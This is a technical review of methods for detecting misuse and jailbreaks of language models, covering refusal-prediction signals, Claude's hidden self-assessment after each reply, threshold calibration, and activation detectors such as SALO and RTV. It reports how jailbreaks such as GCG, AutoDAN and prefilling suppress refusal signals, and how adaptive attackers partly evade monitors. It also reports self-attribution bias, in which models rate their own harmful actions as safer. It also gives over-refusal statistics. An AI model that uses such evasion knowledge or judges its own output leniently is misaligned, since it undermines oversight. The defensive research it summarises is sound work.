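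The same rule does little for GPT-5.2, which made 80% of its errors at the highest confidence. Checking only Llama's less confident predictions would find fewer errors than checking the same number at random, because its confident predictions were right 76.3% of the time, while the published figures imply about 94% for the rest. Before routing by confidence, a provider has to compare its own model's stated confidence with what the model then does.

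Gondil's test used single plain requests in fresh conversations, so it doesn't show how well a model predicts its response to a jailbreak or to a message late in a long conversation.

### Assessing the conversation after the reply

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's replies, the software appends a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then writes a short assessment that states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, followed by a one-sentence explanation. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, users don't see this exchange and it doesn't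 enter the later conversation.

The method needs little extra computation because it reuses the KV cache. As a model processes each token, its attention layers compute two vectors, a key and a value, that later tokens use to draw information from it. The server stores these vectors instead of recomputing them for every new token. When Claude finishes a reply, the cache already covers the whole conversation, so an assessment adds only the short instruction and a few output tokens. A separate classifier has to process the conversation from the beginning, along with its own rules. 凤凰网 reports that the structured part of the assessment takes about ten tokens and that the added computation is less than 2% on real traffic.

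On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. A prompted classifier is a general language model with written instructions for judging harm. These figures measure Claude's agreement with that model, so a harmful conversation counts as a true negative if both miss it and as a false positive if only Claude flags it.

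Claude also learned the task from another model, which makes shared mistakes more likely. 凤凰网 describes two stages of training. First, Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, applied the full safety rules to conversations and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Claude was scored only on the assessment, so that it wouldn't learn to imitate the harmful messages before it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded a valid format, the right flag, category and subcategory, a correct statement of whether Claude had refused, and a priority close to Mythos Preview's. The report mentions that Claude can inherit Mythos Preview's blind spots this way, and a test with the same blind spots would not reveal them.

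Two further results suggest that the method does more than recognise categories memorised in training. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, detection of the missing category hardly fell. Across four model sizes, the share of violations caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest, so a provider with a small model should expect much less from this method than Anthropic gets from a large one.

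Anthropic uses the assessments mainly to find misuse after the fact. Each night the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to the safety team. In one review, the system found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026, it led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. Zhang and colleagues write that other methods had not identified some of this large-scale misuse. These cases are better evidence of added value than the 78% because they don't depend on agreement with another classifier, but they don't show how much misuse the system misses.

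### Whether a model that complied can judge itself

In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) objects that a jailbreak that gets a model to comply may also make it judge that nothing was wrong. A small external classifier is worse at interpreting the conversation, but the prompt that jailbroke the main model hasn't already compromised the classifier. Self-assessment works against such a prompt only if asking the model to reflect stops it from following the attacker's framing.

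Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, provide the strongest evidence for the objection. They had ten models rate the same action in two settings. In one, the model saw the action in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other, the model took the action itself and was then asked to rate it in a follow-up. Models tended to rate the action as safer or more correct in the follow-up.

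The effect was large in some cases. When models wrote software fixes and then rated them, the ratings separated working fixes from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation and 0.92 in a follow-up. The follow-up mostly raised the ratings of broken fixes. In another test, asking in a follow-up made a model five times as likely to approve code it had written after following malicious instructions hidden in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and 0 in the follow-up. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

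Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself. The bias appeared when the code was in the model's own earlier turn, and was strongest when the model had actually generated it. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently help. Khullar and colleagues warn against follow-up questions that save money by sharing a KV cache, which is how Anthropic's system works. They also warn that tests on other models' output can hide the bias. A provider should therefore test self-assessment on conversations in which its own model complied.

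The bias may be weaker in Anthropic's system. Khullar and colleagues mostly asked models to rate their own actions, and did not train them for the task. Anthropic trains Claude to assess conversations, and much of the assessment concerns the user's request, which is harmful or harmless regardless of Claude's reply. The 78% figure doesn't show whether the bias is weaker, because Claude refused some of the harmful requests, and those conversations contain no harmful reply for it to judge leniently.

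Anthropic's test of live blocking addresses the objection more directly. 凤凰网 reports that attacks succeeded 79% of the time without self-assessment and 54% of the time when it could block them. Blocking therefore stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so persuading the model to comply doesn't always persuade it to approve, but most of those attacks still succeeded. The attackers could see which messages the system blocked and try again, which is one reason Anthropic keeps the flags hidden. Hiding them prevents attackers from learning to evade the signal by trial and error, but it also lets the harmful reply reach the user.

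In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) found that some small open models that had been altered to comply with harmful requests still judged those requests to be violations, while others largely stopped doing so. CeSIA's models often called a prompt harmful and answered it, but they gave the judgement and the answer separately, so the result doesn't show that a model would still call the prompt harmful after answering it.

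Moving the transcript to a new conversation avoids most of the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured, but the model then has to process the whole transcript again, including any manipulative text. If a future model learns to deceive, it could lie in the assessment as easily as in the reply, whether or not the assessment happens in a new conversation. O'Shei expects companies to keep independent controls alongside self-assessment.

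### Stated and internal confidence compared

The stated signals need less access than the internal ones, and they are easier for a reviewer to interpret:

| Signal | Available before the reply | Gives a reason | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction of refusal | Yes | If the provider asks for one | Text |
| Assessment after the reply | No | Yes | Text, plus the server's cache to make it cheap |
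| First-token probability | Yes | No | Token probabilities |
| Activation score | Yes | No | Activations |

A reason helps a reviewer sort cases quickly. A flag marked as fraud can go to a different team from one marked as a cyberattack. But the reason is also generated text and may not describe what caused the flag, so a reviewer should check it against the conversation.

Internal scores are much finer than stated confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 85.4% of its predictions the top rating on a five-point scale, so those ratings can't rank the requests within that group. First-token log-odds can rank even requests that the model will almost certainly answer. A provider with access to token probabilities can also get some of this precision from a stated answer by reading the probability of "yes" instead of only the word the model writes.

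Asking the model can still be more accurate than reading its activations when the probe is badly trained. When Wang and colleagues asked models directly whether requests were harmful, the answers were far more accurate than their probes were on new sources. But those requests were plain ones. In a jailbreak, the attacker is trying to mislead the same model that answers the question, and can write text aimed at that question as well as at the request.

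## Setting the alarm threshold and handling borderline requests

A provider has to decide how high a score must be before the monitor raises an alarm, whichever signal it uses. Harmful requests are rare, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than real ones.

### What a false-positive rate means at scale

MULI, the detector that Hu and colleagues built from first-token logits, caught 42.54% of toxic ToxicChat prompts at a 0.1% false-positive rate. If a provider handled a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, MULI would at those rates flag about 425 harmful requests (0.4254 × 1,000) and 999 harmless ones (0.001 × 999,000). The table shows the same calculation for the other thresholds that Hu and colleagues report.

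| False-positive rate | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 240 | 100 | 71% |
| 0.1% | 425 | 999 | 30% |
| 1% | 812 | 9,990 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 983 | 99,900 | 1.0% |

Raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% catches 387 more harmful requests, with about 23 extra false alarms for each. Raising it from 1% to 10% catches another 171, with about 526 extra false alarms for each. A paper that reports a catch rate only at 10% false positives therefore describes a monitor that almost nobody could run on ordinary traffic.

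The share of correct alarms also depends on how common harmful requests are. In ToxicChat's test set, where about 7% of prompts are toxic, 86% of MULI's alarms would be correct at the 1% threshold, compared with 7.5% here.

A provider can infer even less from AUROC about how many alarms to expect. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe that uses the activations of Llama 3.2 3B to predict whether the model is about to refuse. Its AUROC was 0.93, but it detected only 71.9% of refusals at a threshold meant to keep false alarms under 5%. Another probe was used to predict whether an AI agent would follow malicious instructions planted in its tools' output. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at the 5% false-alarm threshold it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once in ten attempts.

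The probe with the higher AUROC can be the worse monitor. When Gao retrained the refusal probe to do well at low false-positive rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8% and raised fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory, and a similar attempt at 5% made detection worse.

### Choosing the threshold and checking it

To set the threshold, the provider needs a sample of harmless traffic that resembles its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) sets its thresholds so that the system refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. This method requires no harm labels, but any harmful requests the system refuses in the sample also count toward the 0.1%.

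The sample also has to be large enough. Gao gives a formula for the smallest number of harmless cases, m, that can support any threshold at all:

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Here α is the highest acceptable false-positive rate and δ is the accepted risk that the true rate is higher. The formula applies when the provider sets the threshold at the highest score in the sample and flags only scores above it. With δ at 5%, the provider needs 59 harmless cases for a 5% false-positive rate, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The cases must be independent, so a thousand messages from one conversation don't count as a thousand cases.

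A larger sample allows a lower threshold, such as the second-highest or third-highest benign score. ToxicChat's 4,721 benign test prompts are slightly too few for this at a 0.1% false-positive rate. To be 95% confident of staying under that rate, a provider would have to set the threshold at the highest benign score, where MULI catches about 24% of toxic prompts instead of 42.5%.

Another approach is to set the threshold by deciding how bad each kind of error is. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on separate validation data, giving the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, this weighting makes a missed attack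 count as much as about 100 false alarms.

Harmless requests that look harmful need a separate test. Besides XSTest's safe prompts, a provider can use the 1,319 in OR-Bench-Hard, including one about creating a convincing online persona for a harmless prank. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six commercial models on both sets and on FalseReject, a newer one. The models themselves refused 0.4 to 2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, 6.2 to 32.8% of OR-Bench-Hard and 15.2 to 45.2% of FalseReject.

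XSTest is therefore close to useless for comparing how often these models over-refuse, but it can still expose a bad monitor, as it did with Wang and colleagues' probes. A provider should keep prompts like XSTest's out of the sample that sets the threshold, because they are much rarer in real traffic. A threshold high enough to let nearly all of them through could miss many harmful requests. Their false-positive rate is still worth measuring separately, since it shows how often the monitor will flag legitimate requests from people such as security researchers and nurses.

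After setting the threshold, the provider should measure the false-positive rate again on new data. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. At that threshold, the probe flagged 5.44% of harmless test sessions, 5.73% of harmless cybersecurity requests and 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. A provider with mostly ordinary coding traffic could lower the threshold to catch more misuse and still keep false positives within the 5% limit.

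A threshold can also produce more false alarms than intended. In Gao's agent test, thresholds meant to allow a false-alarm rate of at most 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce a rate as high as 18.7% less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases probably differed from the calibration cases. An average can hide differences between groups of users too. A text-based monitor in the same test had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in the messaging app Slack.

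### Why long conversations cause more false alarms

The extra chances of a false alarm that come with reading many tokens add up over a conversation. If each of n independent readings has a false-positive rate of p, then:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each reading has a 5% chance of triggering the alarm and readings are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is 22.6% after 5 readings, 40.1% after 10 and 64.2% after 20. Scores for neighbouring tokens usually rise and fall together, so the real chance probably increases more slowly.

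Kramár and colleagues measured the effect with thresholds set on short prompts. Their long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Highest point of a moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
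| Highest-scoring single tokens | 1.12% | 82.1% | 0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Averaging over the whole prompt keeps false alarms low but misses almost every long attack. Using only the highest-scoring tokens misses few of these attacks but raises many false alarms. The probe in the last row, which detects a short stretch of high scores, avoids most errors of both kinds without training on long prompts.

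Calibrating on whole sessions addresses the problem more directly. The provider records the highest score in each harmless session and sets the threshold from those scores, using sessions of the same length as the ones it will monitor. Alfano and colleagues set their false-alarm limit per session because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session. They also use separate thresholds for the user's requests and the model's work, whose harmless scores are distributed differently.

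### The refusal boundary moves

A threshold on a refusal signal can become wrong even when the requests stay the same, because how readily a model refuses depends on the context around the request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt. The average criterion, c, was 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering, and it shifted in the same direction in every model. The effect on sensitivity, d′, was smaller and less consistent.

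If d′ stays at 2.4, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 raises the share of unsafe requests refused from about 74% to 82%, and the share of safe requests refused from about 4% to 7%. These are changes in replies, and Gupta and Tanwisuth did not measure internal signals. Still, a provider whose customers write their own system prompts should check its threshold under several of those prompts.

An image can have a larger effect, even when it is blank. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 17 open models on the 1,319 harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard and 655 harmful ones from OR-Bench. They sent each request once as text alone and once with a plain white image. They tested some models with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings.

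The blank image clearly shifted the refusal threshold in 17 of these settings. It made models stricter in 10 and looser in 7, with changes in c of up to 0.95. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0% of the harmless requests without the image and 74.1% with it. In a version of LLaVA-1.5, refusals of harmful requests fell from 61.8% to 29.3%. In all 14 settings where the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests both changed clearly, they moved in the same direction.

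Photographs had much the same effect in most settings, so the content of the image mattered little. Extra length doesn't explain most of the shifts either, because filler text with as many tokens as the image did not reproduce the shift in 11 of the 15 settings where Zhang and colleagues could compare the two.

They also measured whether the shift appears in the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. They fitted the relationship between this signal and refusal on text-only requests, then used it to predict the image's effect on harmless requests.

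| Model | Actual change in refusals (percentage points) | Change predicted from the signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +27.6 | +15.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Clean version | −16.6 | −13.3 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | −23.7 | −50.8 |
| Kimi-VL | +19.0 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Mixed version | +15.2 | −0.2 |

On text alone, the signal separated Kimi-VL's refusals from its answers with an AUROC of 0.94, but it captured none of the image's effect. In MiMo-VL, it predicted about twice the actual change. A provider therefore needs to calibrate separately for requests with images, and a correction worked out on one model won't carry over to another.

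Earlier messages can also change whether a model refuses a request. Jordan tested nine commercial models on 60 requests for a negative opinion, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about problems it has long known about. In some conversations, the model first received a larger version of the request that it usually refused, such as ranking every agency and calling the ranking objectively correct. Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller request 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after the larger one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%.

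Making a larger request first did not significantly raise compliance with requests from public refusal benchmarks in any of the six models that Jordan tested. But the opinion requests, where the effect did appear, were identical with and without the earlier message, so a threshold calibrated only on opening messages may not suit later ones.

Jordan also counted requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Jordan sent 7,664 benchmark prompts once to each of six models, then resent the refused ones four times, except those in the openly harmful set. The table covers prompts for which two judges agreed on at least three of the four new replies.

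| Model | Refused prompts asked again | Sometimes refused, sometimes answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 297 | 30 (10.1%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,311 | 144 (11.0%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 462 | 9 (1.9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 833 | 75 (9.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 702 | 105 (15.0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 336 | 37 (11.0%) |

These counts are rough because judges disagree most about the replies that matter here. Depending on how Jordan treats disagreements, GPT-5.6 Sol's share ranges from 1.1% to 29.1%. The design also misses prompts that a model happened to answer the first time but would have refused on a later attempt.

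### Which part of the system refused

A refusal a user sees can come from an input classifier that blocks the request, from the model, or from a filter that removes the finished reply. Jordan used each provider's status codes to tell them apart. Of the 7,664 prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, the input classifier blocked 794 and the model refused another 790. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts and the model refused 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for 73.7% of the model's apparent over-refusal. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had no input blocks.

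A blocked request doesn't show whether the model would have refused it. If developers label blocks as refusals when training a monitor, a probe on the model's activations learns partly to imitate the classifier that blocked the requests, and it scores higher for doing so on a test with the same labels. Developers should record blocks separately, or collect the model's replies with the filters off. Blocks also limit what the provider can fix by changing the model, since most of Opus 5's over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard would remain if it were retrained to refuse less.

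Labeling replies by their opening phrases introduces a different error. Phrase matching counted 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's replies as refusals, while the judges counted 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, phrase matching counted too few refusals, 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%.

### What to do with a middling score

A provider can set two thresholds and handle borderline requests separately, as Kramár and colleagues do. Requests that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and a larger model checks those in between. A provider could handle the middle group in other ways, depending on what the score measures and how much damage a wrong answer could do.

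Refusing is the safest response to a harmful request, but most requests that reach a loose threshold are harmless. At MULI's 1% threshold, a provider that refused every flagged request would turn away about 12 harmless requests for every harmful one. That might be acceptable for requests for help with biological weapons, where a single answer could do great damage, but it would be hard to defend for requests about song lyrics.

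Answering normally makes sense when the possible harm is small, or when a high refusal score comes with a low harm score. The provider can still log the request so that it can later spot a pattern across an account. But if the refusal probability is near one half, answering normally leaves it to chance whether the model refuses, so two users who ask the same question may get different treatment.

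Answering with care means helping with the safe part of a request, for example by explaining how a scam works without writing the scam message. Jordan's results suggest that models readily give this kind of help. Jordan rewrote 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or scripts, as requests for explanations of the same topics. Models had sometimes refused the original requests, but they consistently answered 263 of the rewritten versions. This doesn't show that the explanations were harmless or that they met the users' needs.

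A monitor that runs during the reply will block even a safe answer if its score stays high after a harmful request. Alfano and colleagues therefore labelled short stretches of each conversation separately, so that their probe could flag the request and then let a refusal or harmless help through.

Asking for context suits requests whose harm depends on the purpose, such as scanning a network for weaknesses. Honest users can explain their purpose in a sentence, but the explanation shouldn't clear a dangerous request by itself because a dishonest user could make one up. Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that evaluations often score clarifying questions as refusals, which can make asking look worse in tests than it is.

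A second check can decide borderline requests when the score alone isn't enough. With MULI's 1% threshold, this check would run on about 10,800 of the million requests. Users would wait longer for some replies, and the check would have to handle unusually difficult cases well.

Providers can't rely on a system prompt to choose between these responses. Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted 2.4 million replies into six types, including refusal, clarification and safe help. The kind of system prompt was only weakly associated with the type of reply (a Cramér's V of 0.106, on a scale from 0 to 1). If a borderline request needs a clarifying question, the provider should check that the model asked one.

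Gupta and Tanwisuth classified what models wrote, and Jordan measured whether models complied. Neither measured the effect on users, so their results don't show which response people would prefer or which would prevent the most harm. A provider could find out more by randomly assigning different responses to similar borderline requests, then comparing how many users get what they legitimately needed and how many harmful requests succeed on a later attempt.

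## Testing the signal on manipulated requests and informed attackers

A jailbreak works by making refusal unlikely, so a successful one tends to weaken the signal that a refusal monitor relies on. If a manipulated request scores no higher than a harmless one, any threshold low enough to flag it will also flag the harmless request.

### How far jailbreaks lower the signal

*Beyond Surface Alignment* reports a 2025 measurement of the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at each prompt's last token. The similarity fell markedly on jailbreak prompts.

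Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested whether larger drops in similarity go with more successful attacks. They used 100 harmful questions, four small open models and, for each model, 10,000 suffixes (strings of text that attack software adds to the end of a request). The three most successful suffixes lowered the similarity a great deal, while the three least successful barely changed it. Across 990,000 question-suffix pairs per model, a drop one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 in Llama 3.2 1B and about 35 in Llama 2 7B, with the other two models in between.

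A jailbreak can push the signal below its usual level for harmless requests. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested HiddenDetect on ten attack families and four models. HiddenDetect compares activations with refusal-related words. Its AUROC ranged from 0.99 to 0.09, and at the lowest value jailbreaks nearly always scored below harmless prompts. None of these attacks was designed to target HiddenDetect.

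A monitor can have a high catch rate and still miss most of the jailbreaks that work. Suppose an attacker sends 100 jailbreaks, and the model refuses 80 and gives harmful answers to 20. A monitor that flags all 80 refused prompts and 5 of the answered ones has a catch rate of 85%, but it misses 15 of the 20 that worked. A provider should therefore ask for the catch rate on successful jailbreaks, which many papers leave out.

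### Reading the request before the added text

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that a trace of refusal remains earlier in the prompt. Text that an attacker adds after a request can weaken the signal at the end of the prompt, but it can't change the activations on the request itself, because each activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it.

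To test whether those earlier activations contain a useful signal, the researchers used causal tracing. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one that differed in a key word, such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?". They copied a few activations from the model's run on the harmful request into its run on the harmless one, then checked whether the model refused. They repeated this for each token and each group of three neighbouring layers to map where copied activations could cause a refusal.

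Copying the activations of the words before "bomb" had no effect because they are identical in both runs. Copying at "bomb" could cause a refusal from the early layers onwards. Copying at the next token, a question mark, did nothing in the early layers but had its strongest effect in the middle ones. The effect faded over the following tokens and partly returned at the last one.

Forty pairs of requests gave the same overall pattern. In a test with 160 pairs on Llama 3.2 3B, copying three layers at the token after the harmful word caused a refusal more than 60% of the time at the best layers. At the last token, the refusal rate stayed near 30%.

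These experiments show that activations in the middle of a prompt can be enough to cause a refusal, but they don't show that refusal depends on them. It is also unclear what the copied activations represent. They may make the model process the cake request as if it were about a bomb. The trace would then reflect recognised harm, which persists in some jailbreaks after the refusal signal has dropped.

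### How SALO performs

The researchers used these findings to build a detector called SALO (Sparse Activation Localization Operator). It reads a band of middle layers at every token of the prompt (layers 5 to 15 in Llama 3.1 8B, and 10 to 20 in Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). Small filters, each covering three layers and two, three or five tokens, slide over this grid of layers and tokens. SALO keeps each filter's strongest response anywhere in the prompt, then combines these responses into one score. The researchers trained it on about 5,500 safe and unsafe prompts, removing any marked as jailbreaks.

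They compared SALO with a plain linear probe and two older kinds of detector. A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds improbable, using

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p(token))

GradSafe calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make a compliant reply more likely. It then compares these changes with those for known harmful prompts.

The table gives the percentage of attack prompts that each detector caught, at a threshold that flagged 10% of XSTest's safe prompts. GCG adds text after the request and needs access to the model's parameters. AutoDAN produces readable prompts, and prefilling needs control over the start of the reply.

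| Detector | Llama: GCG | Llama: AutoDAN | Llama: prefilling | Mistral: GCG | Mistral: AutoDAN | Mistral: prefilling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity filter | 100 | 67.2 | 43.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GradSafe | 76.4 | 76.0 | 12.0 | 36.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Plain probe | 64.2 | 98.8 | 87.3 | 71.0 | 32.0 | 68.1 |
| SALO | 85.4 | 100 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

SALO is the only detector here without a serious failure. The perplexity filter catches all the GCG prompts, whose added text looks like gibberish, but on Mistral it catches none of the AutoDAN prompts, which are readable. The researchers suggest that GradSafe fails because these attacks already make the model likely to begin with a compliant response, which leaves little signal in the gradient.

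AUROC on XSTest would not have predicted these failures. On Mistral, the plain probe had a higher AUROC on XSTest than SALO did (0.970 against 0.932), but it caught less than a third of the AutoDAN prompts.

The result for AutoDAN on Mistral is the most convincing because 96.8% of those prompts worked without a detector. SALO caught 98.8% of all the AutoDAN prompts, so it must have caught nearly all the successful ones. The result for GCG on Llama is harder to interpret. Only 11.7% of those prompts worked without a detector, and SALO missed 14.6% of all the GCG prompts, so the ones it missed could include every successful one.

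A detector that read the refusal direction at the last token did far worse. With the same training data and layers, it caught 0.4% of GCG prompts on Llama and none on Qwen. This is consistent with GCG suppressing the signal at that token, but the threshold was also too strict for this detector, which caught only 13% of plain harmful requests on Llama.

### False alarms on the same kind of text

Another result suggests caution about all these catch rates. When the researchers averaged activations over the whole prompt before comparing them with the refusal direction, the detector flagged every jailbreak in all three families. But on Llama it caught only 32% of plain harmful requests, and its AUROC on XSTest was 0.49, about the same as guessing. The detector was probably responding to something else about the jailbreaks, such as their length or format.

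A monitor should get credit for detecting an attack only if it lets through harmless text of the same kind. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) gives an extreme example, using a probe on the first few tokens of the reply. On Llama, the probe stopped every attack in which the harmful part of the reply came after a harmless opening. It also stopped every harmless reply in the matching test, so it was reacting to the style of the opening.

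SALO also needs to be tested on harmless requests that match the jailbreaks in length and format. The researchers expect its false-positive rate on ordinary traffic to be negligible because XSTest's safe prompts are unusually hard, but a provider would have to measure it. Long documents are a particular concern because SALO uses the strongest response anywhere in the prompt and was trained only on prompts of up to 400 tokens. Kramár and colleagues found that probes relying on the highest-scoring tokens raised many false alarms on long prompts.

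Using the strongest response is nevertheless essential to SALO's results. When the researchers replaced it with an average, detection of AutoDAN on Llama fell from 100% to 0%. The wider filters mattered much less. With filters that covered only one layer and one token, SALO still caught 80.0% of GCG prompts and 98.0% of AutoDAN prompts. The exact band of layers was not critical either, as long as it covered the middle of the model. A provider might therefore get most of the benefit from a simpler probe that reads every token and keeps the highest score.

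### What added text can still change

SALO flagged 98.3% of plain harmful requests on Llama but only 85.4% of GCG prompts, which are similar requests with text added at the end. The added text can't have changed the activations on the request, so it must have lowered the score in some other way.

SALO's design probably explains this. Adding text leaves nearly all the earlier filter responses in place, so each filter's strongest response can rise but can hardly fall. The final score is a weighted sum of these strongest responses. If a filter has a negative weight, a stronger response from it lowers the score and can cancel out the evidence from the request.

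A simpler score avoids this problem. Suppose a probe gives each token a score s that depends only on that token and the ones before it, and the monitor uses the highest score in the user's message. If the original request has n tokens and an attacker adds k more, then

max(s_1, ..., s_n, ..., s_{n+k}) ≥ max(s_1, ..., s_n)

A request that triggers this monitor by itself will still trigger it no matter what text follows, but the monitor is also more likely to raise false alarms on long messages.

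This guarantee does not cover text placed before the request or a request the attacker has reworded, because both change the activations on the request itself. The argument about word order therefore doesn't guarantee SALO's good results on readable jailbreaks, which come from tests. The method also depends on the model recognising the harm. The researchers warn that an encoded request may leave no trace if the model doesn't decode its meaning, and they recommend decoding such text first or adding an external classifier.

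### An attacker who knows about SALO

The researchers also tested SALO against an attacker with full access to the model, SALO and its threshold. The attacker used a version of GCG to try to obtain a harmful answer and lower SALO's score at the same time. The test used 70 harmful requests on Qwen2.5 7B.

| Attack | Prompts SALO caught | Harmful answers | Harmful answers that SALO missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
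| Ordinary GCG | 98.6% | 25.7% | 1.4% |
| GCG adapted to SALO | 84.3% | 7% | 1.4% |

The adapted attack got 11 of the 70 prompts past SALO, but only one produced an answer the researchers counted as harmful. In other cases, the added text made the prompt so confusing that the model no longer answered the original question. For example, a request about manipulating financial markets led to a reply about a programming tool. The prompt that succeeded made a dishonest but not very dangerous request, for a review of a product the writer had never tried.

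The test is too small to establish the researchers' conclusion that an attacker can't suppress the trace without destroying the harmful meaning. With one success in 70, the true rate could be as high as about 8%. The attacker had only 50 optimisation steps, compared with 600 in a similar test of another detector. The setting also gave evasion a high priority, which reduced attack success from 25.7% to 7%. An attacker who balanced evasion and attack success better, or who used another type of attack, might do better.

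*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* reports a less encouraging result for its own probe. The attacker generated 21 versions of each attack and kept the one with the lowest probe score. The probe caught 65% of these on Llama, where 30% of attacks still succeeded, and none on Mistral. This approach takes far less effort than an optimisation method, but seeing the probe's score requires more access than an ordinary user has.

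### Looking for unusual patterns

A monitor can also look for combinations of readings that ordinary requests don't produce. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) found that informed attackers could get past JBShield, an earlier activation-based detector, about half the time. Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), looks for such combinations.

RTV measures the cosine similarity between a request's activations and the refusal direction at three layers of Llama 3 8B (18, 25 and 32) and the last five tokens. This gives a list of 15 numbers, f. Derya and Sunar calculated the mean, μ, and the covariance, Σ, of these lists for 100 harmless requests and separately for 100 plainly harmful ones. The covariance describes how much the numbers vary and which of them tend to rise and fall together. RTV then computes a new request's Mahalanobis distance from each group:

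d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

To see why this helps, suppose two cosines each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in ordinary requests, with a correlation of 0.9. A request with values of 0.1 and 0.1 has a distance of about 1.0. A request with 0.1 and −0.1 has a distance of about 4.5, even though each value alone is just as common. A jailbreak that lowers the refusal signal in one layer but not in another could therefore stand out.

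RTV uses the smaller of the two distances and flags requests that are far from both groups. It can detect manipulation without examples of jailbreaks. But plainly harmful requests form one of the reference groups, so RTV treats them as normal. It can't replace a monitor for harm because it relies on the model to refuse these requests.

At a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary requests, RTV caught all 164 jailbreaks aimed at JBShield. At a threshold meant to flag 1%, it caught 133, or 81%. These thresholds are imprecise because the test had only 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful requests. At the 5% threshold, RTV flagged 7 of the harmless ones.

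Derya and Sunar also tested nine other attack families with 50 prompts each, at the 5% threshold. RTV caught every prompt in five families and 96% in a sixth, but did worse on the remaining three:

| Attack | RTV | JBShield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 88% | 98% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 97% |
| PAIR | 58% | 77% |

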